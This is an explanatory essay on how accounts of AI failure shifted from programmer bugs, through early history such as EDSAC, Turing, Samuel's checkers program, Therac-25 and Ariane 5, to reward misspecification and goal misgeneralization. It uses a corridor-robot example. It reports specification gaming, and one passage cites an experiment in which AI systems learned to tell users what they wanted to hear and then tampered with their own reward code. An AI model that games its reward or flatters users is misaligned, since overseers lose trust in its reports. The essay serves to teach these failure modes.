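# How explanations of AI failure moved from coding bugs to learned goals

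## Where the cause of a failure can lie: code, specification or training

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system does something its makers or users did not want, whether or not anyone comes to harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written for governments, similarly defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. This definition covers both a crashed program and a robot that walks to the wrong room. The cause may lie in the code, in the specification of what the code has to do or, for a system that learns, in its training.

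### Programs, rewards and policies

A program is a set of instructions for a computer, written by programmers as source code that other people can read and check. A specification states explicitly what the program must do. For a lift controller, it might include "the doors stay shut while the car is moving". If the doors open between floors because a programmer typed the wrong condition, the code departs from its specification, and engineers call this an implementation error, or bug. If the lift carries people to a burning floor because nobody wrote a line about fires, the code meets its specification, and the fault is in the specification.

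Learning systems complicate this, because programmers write a training procedure instead of specifying the behaviour for each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a number in return and gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive numbers for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. The reward function assigns a number $R(s, a, s')$ to each move from a state $s$, by way of an action $a$, to a next state $s'$. Training produces a policy, a function $\pi$ that gives an action for each state. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

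So the reward function does much of the work that a written specification does for an ordinary program, and it can fall short in similar ways. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, separate three levels, using a mug-carrying robot of their own. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a reasonable time and with nothing broken. The designer writes down something simpler, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. Then there is what the robot does once it is at work. Their middle level takes in both the rule as the designers state it and the rule as the computer executes it. A typing mistake can separate those two, so it helps to split them, which leaves four things that can come apart:

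- the intended objective: what the designers want, whether or not they have managed to state it;
- the stated reward: the scoring rule they settle on;
- the reward as coded: the numbers that the running program gives out;
- the learned goal: the outcome that the trained policy competently pursues.

"Goal" in the last line describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well. They don't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it.

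Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it encounters later. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) studies faults that researchers planted in learning agents. One case, whose label includes the words "No code bug," is a controller for cooling a data centre that was trained on summer weather and then used in winter.

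### A robot, a corridor and a coin

In this example, a robot starts in cell 5 of a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. It moves one cell left or right per step. A coin lies in cell 10, and the designers want the robot to fetch it. The episode ends when the robot reaches the coin, or after 100 steps if it doesn't. Except in case (b), the stated reward is +1 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The learning algorithm works properly throughout.

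In case (a), a programmer types −1 where the stated reward has +1. The robot now loses a point for touching the coin and scores 0 on any route that stays within cells 1 to 9, so training produces a robot that avoids the coin. An investigator could find the error by comparing the code with the stated reward or, more quickly, by placing the robot in cell 9, moving it one step to the right and reading the reward. The repair is to correct the sign and then retrain the robot. Retraining is easy to forget, but it is necessary because the existing policy was trained on the old rewards and changing the reward code does not alter it.

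In case (b), the code correctly implements the stated reward, but the reward itself is the problem. As Dharna and colleagues point out, rewarding only final success can leave a learning system with almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Here they add +0.1 for every step the robot moves. Walking straight to the coin takes 5 steps and earns 5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.5, while pacing up and down for all 100 steps earns 10. The best possible score is 10.9, which the robot gets by pacing for 94 steps, which brings it back to cell 5, and then walking to the coin. Both strategies score far higher than the direct walk the designers intended.

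Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the stated objective but defeats the intended one. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute it to a misstated task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss.

In case (b), the code matches the stated reward, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the fault. The investigator has to compare the reward with people's judgement. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes taking two runs that people agree on how to rank and checking whether the reward function ranks them the same way. People would rank the five-step fetch above the hundred steps of pacing, but the fetch earns 1.5 points and the pacing earns 10. The same paper recommends reporting the true reward and the shaping reward separately, which would also have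 revealed the fault, because the pacing robot has 10 points from steps and none from coins.

Deleting the bonus is one repair. There is a neater one if the designers still need the guidance. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university lecture slides, shows the problem with a bicycle that pays 1 per step and earns 100 at its destination. Add a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction and a move forward nets +2 while a move back costs 1. Every trip there and back now makes a profit of 1, so going round and round beats arriving. The slides explain a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and pay only the difference between one state and the next:

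$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. In the corridor they count equally, so $\gamma = 1$. If the potential is 0.1 times the cell number, a step to the right earns 0.1 and a step to the left loses 0.1, so the total bonus depends only on where the robot starts and ends. Fetching the coin still earns 1.5, while pacing that finishes where it began earns 0. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. The bonus does not make the robot hurry, since fetching the coin on step 99 also earns 1.5. Designers who care about speed have to add an incentive for it, such as a small penalty per step.

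Whether the original bonus does any damage also depends on the corridor. With a limit of 5 steps instead of 100, fetching earns 1.5 and pacing earns 0.5, so the flawed reward produces the behaviour the designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues likewise conclude from video games that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment.

In case (c), there is no bonus and the sign is correct. The reward is +1 for the coin and 0 otherwise, in both the specification and the code. But in every training episode the coin is in cell 10, so a policy of going to the coin and a policy of going to cell 10 both score 1 every time. According to Shah and colleagues, which policy the robot learns depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. If it learns to go to cell 10 and the coin is then moved to cell 1, it still navigates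 competently to cell 10 but scores 0. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities under distribution shift but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a richer version in a video game.

An investigator here would need a record of where the coin lay during training and fresh tests that move it, because neither the code nor the stated reward would help. Only tests with the coin in cells 1 to 4 expose the problem, since a coin in any of cells 6 to 9 lies on the way to cell 10 and the robot picks it up by accident. Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidents by calculating how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it anyway. The fix is to vary the training, with coins on both sides of the starting point. In their game, placing the coin at random in just 2%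 of the training levels greatly improved the results.

In case (d) the coin is back in cell 10, but the corridor is darker than it was in training, and the robot shuffles between cells 6 and 7 until its steps run out. As in case (c), it scores 0 and distribution shift is involved, but here no destination would explain its movements. This is an ability failure, because the robot can no longer do the task in the new conditions. Shah and colleagues produced one by turning an agent's view upside down, after which the agent got stuck near the top of the map. An investigator would check the camera and the motors first, then ask what lighting the robot was trained in. Possible fixes are a better sensor, training in the dark, or a rule that the robot works only with the lights on.

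Robots (c) and (d) both score 0 in the corridor, but competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than incompetence. In the game that Shah and colleagues used, an agent that had learned to follow a partner kept following when the partner led it wrong, and it accumulated negative reward. Doing nothing, or acting at random, would usually have earned 0 or 1. A repair for one kind of failure can also worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions should fix some incompetence, but if the policy ranks outcomes wrongly, they help it reach the wrong outcome more efficiently. Likewise, a brighter lamp would fix robot (d) but would only help robot (c) travel more smoothly to cell 10, the wrong place.

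### Telling the causes apart

The final scores alone cannot distinguish (a), (c) and (d), because all three scores are 0. It helps to ask what score the program would have given the behaviour the designers wanted.

| Case | Robot's score | Score as coded for fetching the coin directly | What the robot does | What has come apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sign error | 0 | −1 | Stays off the coin | Stated reward and reward as coded |
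| (b) Step bonus | 10 | 1.5 | Paces | Intended objective and stated reward |
| (c) Moved coin | 0 | 1 | Goes to cell 10 | Reward and learned goal |
| (d) Dim light | 0 | 1 | Shuffles between cells 6 and 7 | None of the four; the ability is missing |

In (a) and (b) the robot earns more of the coded reward than it would by fetching the coin directly, which suggests a fault in the reward. In (c) and (d) it earns less, which suggests a fault in the training or the equipment. Langosco and colleagues use a similar contrast to separate misstated rewards from wrongly learned goals. A misbehaving system scores highly on the coded reward in the first case and poorly in the second.

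Researchers differ on what counts as a specification fault. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition, leaving the coin in cell 10 every time is a specification fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes the specification as incorrect in cases like (b) and underspecified in cases like (c). Shah and colleagues, by contrast, call the specification correct when the feedback in training was correct. Their narrower definition is more useful to an investigator because it separates (b), where the reward has to be rewritten, from (c), where rewriting it would not help.

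The word "bug" can also cover different kinds of fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* uses the term "value-tuning bug" for a planted fault that cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, which makes it sensible for the agent to camp beside small treasures. If the designers had settled on 10 and somebody typed 1.5, this is an implementation error like (a). If they chose 1.5 themselves, it is a badly stated reward like (b). The code looks the same in both cases, so only a record of what the designers decided can distinguish them.

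Failures can also have causes outside these four cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a dozen places to look when a project fails, including the simulator, the evaluation protocol and the deployment pipeline. Rudner and Toner add that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent.

A single incident can also have several causes. Suppose the designers keep the +0.1 bonus but train with the five-step limit, under which the bonus does no harm. Months later an operator raises the limit to 100 and lets training continue, and the robot begins to pace. The pacing requires both the bonus and the longer limit. One long test run after the retraining would have caught the problem before the robot went back to work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can state a goal imperfectly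 and the system can then also generalize it badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment that combined the two. Researchers trained AI systems in settings that offered small opportunities for specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and the systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change the reward function.

Who has to act on a failure depends on the cause investigators find. The programmer fixes a bug, whoever decided what to reward corrects a bad reward, and whoever chose the training situations fills a gap in training. If investigators of the pacing robot blame only the operator's setting, they will put the limit back to 5 steps but leave the bonus in the code, and the robot could start pacing again if somebody raises the limit.

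## 1945–1968: the programmer's mistake as the default explanation

The engineers who built the first stored-program computers, which keep their instructions in the same memory as their data, expected programming to be straightforward. Maurice Wilkes and colleagues built one of these machines, the EDSAC, at Cambridge University, and it ran its first programs in May 1949. *The Discovery of Debugging* (Cox, 2008) reports that the second program, meant to print prime numbers, failed. The machine's log for May 7 records "programme incorrect", and a correct version ran two days later. In his memoir, Wilkes wrote that in June, while walking between the computer and the equipment for punching paper tape, he realised that he would spend a good part of his remaining life "finding errors in" his own programs.

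Wilkes told this story decades later, in the memoir and in a 1979 talk. Spinellis, in *Debugging had to be discovered!*, tracked down a recording of the talk. A surviving tape of one of Wilkes's uncorrected programs from 1949 is better evidence than his memory. Campbell-Kelly (1990), in *The Airy Tape*, considers the program the first real application for a stored-program computer and uses it to show how little the early programmers had anticipated debugging. It was supposed to solve the Airy equation, a differential equation that helps explain rainbows. Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999) reports 20 mistakes in its 126 lines, some as small as a V punched for a U. Another was a single-precision number where double precision was needed, and Cox notes that nobody fixed it for 41 years.

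### The debugging routine

Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill turned this experience into practical advice in their 1951 textbook, *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, which they revised in 1957. They warned that a program rarely works the first time, and explained why a machine needs more careful instructions than the human "computers" who had done such calculations by hand. Because a machine can't sensibly extend its instructions when something unexpected comes up, as a person can, the programmer has to foresee every contingency.

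Before running a program, the programmer took as many subroutines as possible from the laboratory's library of tested ones. In one of the book's examples, only 23 of 192 instructions were new. The programmer then proofread the rest against a list of likely mistakes: two subroutines in the same storage locations, a loop that repeats the wrong number of times, or a result overwritten while it is still needed. Many of these mistakes were clerical, and someone who knew little mathematics could catch them.

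If the program still failed, the programmer could run it one instruction at a time and watch the displays, but Wilkes and colleagues found this slow and inefficient. They preferred what they called the post-mortem method, which was to let the machine run until it stopped, then load a small program that printed the contents of part of the memory. A refined version printed only what had changed since the start. Because a post-mortem showed only the final state, they also used traces, which printed the instructions as the machine carried them out, so that the programmer could find exactly where the program departed from the intended sequence. Traces slowed the program down a great deal and worked best on short programs with intricate branching.

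The practice spread quickly. The Centre for Computing History's *74434 File of Check Routines* lists a March 1951 note on the Cambridge post-mortem routines among the papers of LEO, the Lyons catering company's office computer.

All these techniques compare what the program did with what the programmer meant it to do. They are good at finding implementation errors, but they take the programmer's intention as given. Wilkes and colleagues saw that this was not enough, because a program can run smoothly to the end and still give wrong answers, perhaps because the programmer chose a poor numerical method. They therefore advised separate mathematical checks, such as repeating a calculation with smaller steps. But choosing a poor method was also the programmer's mistake, and it was natural to think that every error came from either the programmer or a broken machine.

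### Turing's two kinds of error

Hardware faults were a serious problem for early computers. At Manchester, where the mathematician Alan Turing worked, users ran test routines on the computer every day before they began, and they repeated calculations in short pieces to check that the answers agreed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called mechanical or electrical faults that make a machine behave differently from its design "errors of functioning". He distinguished them from "errors of conclusion", which are false outputs, such as a machine typing "0 = 1", and can arise only once people attach a meaning to what the machine prints.

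Turing drew the distinction to answer the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. The claim holds for errors of functioning in an ideal machine, which by definition never breaks down, but not for errors of conclusion. A bug is an error of conclusion, since the hardware correctly carries out the wrong instructions. Turing's own example was a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do. This method will occasionally give a false answer even when the hardware works and the program is what its author intended, so errors of conclusion also include failures that checking the program for mistakes would not catch.

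Turing also answered an argument that Ada Lovelace had made in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". According to a later variant, machines can never surprise us. Turing replied that they surprised him frequently, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He attributed the opposite view to the false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a number they hadn't tried.

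A surprised programmer can still go back and do the calculation properly, but Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary computation, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, and the Cambridge debugging routine relied on this too. Turing proposed to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly with signals of reward and punishment, much as in reinforcement learning. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to count the experiment a success.

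Turing considered how a machine's rules could change if they already describe everything it will do. He answered that learning changes only less important rules, which are valid for a time, while the rules for changing them stay fixed. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. Ten years later, two scientists disagreed in print about a machine of this kind.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

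Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1952 he still held something close to the default explanation, but by 1960 he had changed his mind. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes his earlier view that machines had no will or purpose of their own and that the danger in them lay in the human stupidity they embodied.

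Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He rejected both the saying and the comfort people drew from it, that they can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. He allowed that it may well be possible in principle to understand everything a machine does. But understanding takes time, and a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it, when criticism is too late to help.

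Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. It reviewed records of earlier games and adjusted how much weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, it could clearly beat its programmer. He concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, and he credited them with originality in both their tactics and the weighting behind them.

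Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of launching missiles. It couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, in which somebody has to define winning. If that definition differs from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that meets the definition but destroys the country. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene once a fast machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

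Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those specified intentions by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who disagreed, he said, had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

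Most people who worked with computers would probably have sided with Samuel. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, recorded the cliché that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. On this view, the exception covers Turing's errors of functioning but not bugs, because a computer running a program with a bug is still doing what it was programmed to do.

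Part of the dispute between Wiener and Samuel was not a real disagreement. The bottle factory and the war game don't contradict Samuel, since in both cases the machine pursues exactly the purpose people gave it, and the fault is in the specification. Wiener himself wrote of a purpose "put into" the machine. They did disagree about the checkers program, where Wiener thought that learning had produced something its author had not supplied.

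### How the checkers program learned

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described the program in detail in 1959. It looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum:

$$S = w_1 t_1 + w_2 t_2 + \dots + w_{16} t_{16}$$

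Each term $t$ measures one difference between the two sides, such as how freely their pieces can move, and each weight $w$ sets how much that difference counts. Samuel supplied 38 such terms, and the program used 16 at a time. It also computed a separate term, the advantage in pieces, which Samuel did not let the learning procedure alter.

To adjust the weights, the program needed a way to detect wrong scores. Samuel relied on the fact that looking ahead gives a more reliable score than evaluating the board directly. At each turn, the program compared the direct score saved from its previous move with the look-ahead score of the current position. Samuel called the difference delta. If the saved score was 5 and the look-ahead score was 20, delta was 15. The first score had been too low, so the terms that had counted in the program's favour should have had more weight and those that had counted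 against it should have had less.

A single delta proves little, so the program kept a running correlation for each term, based on how often the sign of its contribution had matched the sign of delta. For a new term, each match moved the correlation a sixteenth of the way towards 1, and each mismatch moved it as far towards −1. These steps became smaller as the term saw more use. The program gave the maximum weight to the term with the highest correlation and set the other weights lower by powers of two. If one term had a correlation of 0.7 and another of 0.2, the ratio was 3.5, which the program rounded down to 3, giving the first term $2^3 = 8$ times the weight of the second. A negative correlation reversed the term's sign. After each move, the program also added one to a count for the term with the lowest correlation. When a term's count reached eight, the program moved it to the back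 of the reserve list and replaced it with another.

The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed throughout a game. In the first version, Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, on the theory that Alpha was stuck and needed a large change.

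In the first 28 games the learning worked, but erratically. Alpha won three of the first seven games against Beta, six of the next seven, five of the third seven and two of the last seven. At least 20 different terms held the top weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. By the end, people who played the program called it a better-than-average player. Samuel then looked for the causes of the instability. One cause he found was that when an opponent blundered, delta rose, and the program credited features of its own position that had not caused the rise. He changed the learning rule so that a rise in delta led to smaller corrections than a fall. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. For part of these tests, an ordinary bug also stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights.

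### What "put in" covers

Samuel was right about where the program's behaviour came from. He wrote the rules of play, the list of terms and the procedure for changing the weights. Given the same starting weights and the same games, that procedure produces the same final weights. The program also did not develop a purpose of its own. Samuel had fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand, and he described it as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

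But he also explained that reversing that sign would make the program play give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and that learning would only make it better at giving them away. If the sign were reversed by accident, as it was when the corridor robot's programmer typed −1 for +1, the machine would seem to be trying to lose while its programmer wanted it to win. The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" would still hold, because somebody put the minus sign in. The claim about "the intentions of the human programmer" would fail unless "intention" means whatever the programmer happened to specify, which would make the claim true by definition.

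A footnote in the 1959 paper raises another awkward case. The learning procedure adjusts the score of the present position to agree with the score found by looking ahead. Samuel noticed that a program could make the two agree perfectly by using a term unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so delta, the difference between the two scores, would always be zero. Samuel blocked this case of specification gaming by requiring the piece-advantage term to stay in the score. The principle that machines do only what people tell them would not have prevented it, because a program that counted squares would have been doing exactly what it was told.

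The phrase "put in" also leaves out the weights. In his abstract, Samuel calls their correct signs and relative values "unknown and unspecified", and the purpose of the experiment was to have the machine find them. The values it found depended on the games it played as well as on his code. In Turing's terms, Samuel wrote the constitution, and the ordinary laws came partly from the games. When the learning went badly, Samuel could not identify any single weight as the mistake, so he revised the procedure and ran the games again.

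The program escaped control, as Wiener claimed, only in the limited sense that Samuel had given up the ability to say beforehand how it would play. It took about 30 seconds over a move and regularly printed its 12 leading terms, and Samuel could restore an earlier set of weights at any time. Nothing in checkers supports Wiener's fear of a machine too fast to stop. The program was also weaker than Wiener's account suggests. After 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner, and years later *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that an improved version could not outplay checkers masters.

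In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel recalled that players well below master level had found ways to lead the improved version into positions where it played very badly. At first he could not see how to fix this. By 1983 he thought the whole approach had been flawed. The program's information about expert play had come through him, an outsider to the game, and the learning procedure assigned credit and blame more or less indiscriminately. These flaws were the programmer's doing, as Samuel had always maintained, even though none of them was an implementation error.

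Samuel did not come round to Wiener's view of the dangers. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his 1981 comments he described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and largely unjustified. That is a fair verdict for the machines of their day. But their positions on where to look for the cause of a failure are more compatible than either man allowed. Samuel held that some human choice lies behind the machine's behaviour, and Wiener warned that the person who made the choice may have had no idea what would result.

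### From careful programmers to software engineering

Learning programs were a curiosity in the 1960s, and the size of ordinary programs did more to challenge the default explanation that failures were the programmer's mistake. Wilkes's Airy program had 126 lines and one author, who could in principle have found every mistake by rereading it more carefully. By the mid-1960s, manufacturers had hundreds of programmers working on a single operating system, which no one person could read or understand in full.

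In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought about 50 specialists to Garmisch in West Germany to discuss the problem. The organisers chose the title "software engineering" as a provocation, implying that programming still lacked the theory and discipline it needed and that established branches of engineering already had. Peter Naur and Brian Randell, who edited the conference report, arranged the discussions around the design, production and servicing of software. The participants talked about how to divide a large system into parts that separate teams can build, how to estimate a schedule and notice when it is slipping, and how to test a system before customers depend on it. Some researchers also advocated proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an approach that others would soon criticise.

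The participants disagreed about how bad things were. Some spoke of a "software crisis", but Kenneth Kolence disliked the word and pointed out that sorting and payroll programs worked well enough. He thought the trouble lay with certain kinds of systems whose requirements exceeded what anyone yet knew how to deliver.

The search for causes now extended beyond the individual programmer. A programmer might still have typed the wrong instruction, but the cause could also be a problem that more careful programming would not have fixed, such as a manager leaving no time for testing or two teams working from different descriptions of the interface between their programs.

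## 1969–2003: accident inquiries find the fault in the requirements

In 1969, a year after the Garmisch conference, the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a method for proving that a program meets its specification. Debugging can only show that a program works on the inputs someone has tried, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows. If engineers could prove all their programs correct, implementation errors would disappear. Critics soon argued that many other problems would remain, and over the next three decades accident investigators found such problems in the requirements.

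### What a proof covers

Hoare's paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, rests on a formula that people now write as

$$\{P\}\ \text{program}\ \{Q\}$$

The formula means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the program runs, and the program finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ is true afterwards.

Suppose a program tops up a 100-litre tank by filling half of whatever space remains, and its specification forbids a level above 100:

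```
{level ≤ 100}
room := 100 − level
fill := room / 2
level := level + fill
{level ≤ 100}
```

The sign := gives the variable on its left the value on its right. The proof starts from the postcondition and works upwards. Hoare's rule is that a statement about x is true after the line x := e if the same statement, with e in place of x, is true before it. So level ≤ 100 holds after the third line if level + fill ≤ 100 holds before it. That holds if level + room/2 ≤ 100 before the second line, which holds if level + (100 − level)/2 ≤ 100 before the first. This condition simplifies to level ≤ 100, which is the precondition, so the proof is complete.

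The proof covers only starting levels up to 100. From 110, the program ends at 105 and the postcondition fails, although the proof contains no mistake. Also, "level" is a number in the computer's memory, which can differ from the amount in the tank. If the gauge sticks at 60 while the tank contains 95 litres, the program adds 20 more and 15 litres spill.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticized program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, teach it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would give the long, tedious proofs about real programs that scrutiny. They also pointed out that somebody has to turn what people want into a formal specification, and no formal proof can show that the specification matches what they want. Software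 that checks proofs has since weakened the first argument, but the second still holds. If the tank really holds 80 litres, the proof above is still valid but useless.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that a proof can be conclusive about an abstract machine, whose behaviour is fixed by definition, but that claims about a physical machine rest on observation and experiment, which are never conclusive. The article infuriated many who worked on verification, and ten of them wrote to the journal in protest. But Hoare had already acknowledged in 1969 that a proven program could still fail because of a fault in the hardware or in the compiler, which translates the program for the machine. The dispute was mostly about how much these limits mattered in practice, which logic alone could not settle.

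### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it used a much stronger electron beam, with a current about 100 times greater according to Leveson. A turntable moved different equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the machine fired the stronger beam with the electron-mode equipment in place, the patient received an enormous dose.

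Leveson and Turner describe an experienced operator setting up a man's ninth treatment at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on March 21, 1986. He was to receive 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. She typed x for X-ray instead of e for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return through the other entries, which were right. The screen showed "beam ready" and she switched the beam on.

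The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", an error the manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose of 6 units, though the operator had requested 202. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations indicated that he could have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later.

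The fault was a race condition, which means that the outcome depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. Several such tasks in the Therac-25 shared the same variables:

1. The operator typed x and reached the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task marked the data entry as complete.
2. A second task read the entry, chose beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
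3. The program was supposed to look out for edits during this time. It divided the wait into several shorter delays, but it checked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off at the end of the first delay.
4. The operator changed x to e during one of the later delays. The screen showed the correction, and a third task read the new value and turned the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings stayed as they were.
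5. The software apparently had no check that the two matched.

A slower operator might never have triggered the fault. It was an implementation error in the strict sense, because the machine did not deliver the prescription shown on the screen. Hoare's 1969 rules did not cover concurrent tasks, though other researchers extended them in the 1970s. Even with the extended rules, somebody would have had to write the postcondition "the beam and the turntable agree", and anyone who had thought of that could also have added a check for it.

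An older AECL machine, the Therac-20, contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students made all sorts of mistakes and corrected them in creative ways, and Borger traced the blown fuses to certain editing sequences. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so its users lost some time but no patient was in danger. AECL had left such hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied largely on software, so the same error was lethal there.

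AECL was slow to find the error because it kept settling on causes it had not confirmed. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the failure but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. The company modified its machines and told users that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. That December, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and x-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. When they asked AECL, it sent two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn and said there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was why the staff had not believed it was an overdose.

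In Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that an overdose was impossible, and they suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her to repeat what she had done until the message appeared. They found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

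AECL first told hospitals to disable the cursor-up key. The second Yakima overdose, in January 1987, came from a different coding error. A one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and when it was zero the program skipped its check of the turntable. Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing flaws one by one had not made the machine safe, because complex software always contains another bug. They argued that a machine that depends on software has to be safe even when the software has bugs.

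The most famous software accident of the period did involve bad code, but in the same article Leveson and Turner called it "fairly unique" in this respect. Most computer-related accidents, they wrote, involved errors in the requirements, such as omissions or mishandled conditions.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on June 4, 1996, was closer to this usual pattern. It lasted about 40 seconds. The rocket carried two identical inertial reference computers, one active and one in reserve, to work out its position and orientation. Their software came from Ariane 4 and included a function that aligned the system before liftoff. Leveson explains in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the function produced meaningful results only on the ground. Ariane 4's engineers had let it run for a while after liftoff so that they could restart a countdown quickly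 after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and could not use the feature.

The function converted a value that depended on horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. In Hoare's notation, with $v$ for the value and $n$ for the integer:

$$\{-32768 \le v \le 32767\}\quad n := \text{integer}(v)\quad \{n = v \text{ without its fraction}\}$$

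On Ariane 4 the precondition always held. In lecture slides on the accident, Easterbrook (2005) notes that the engineers' analysis had found an overflow physically impossible. They were also trying to keep the processor's workload below 80%, so they left the conversion without a routine to handle an overflow.

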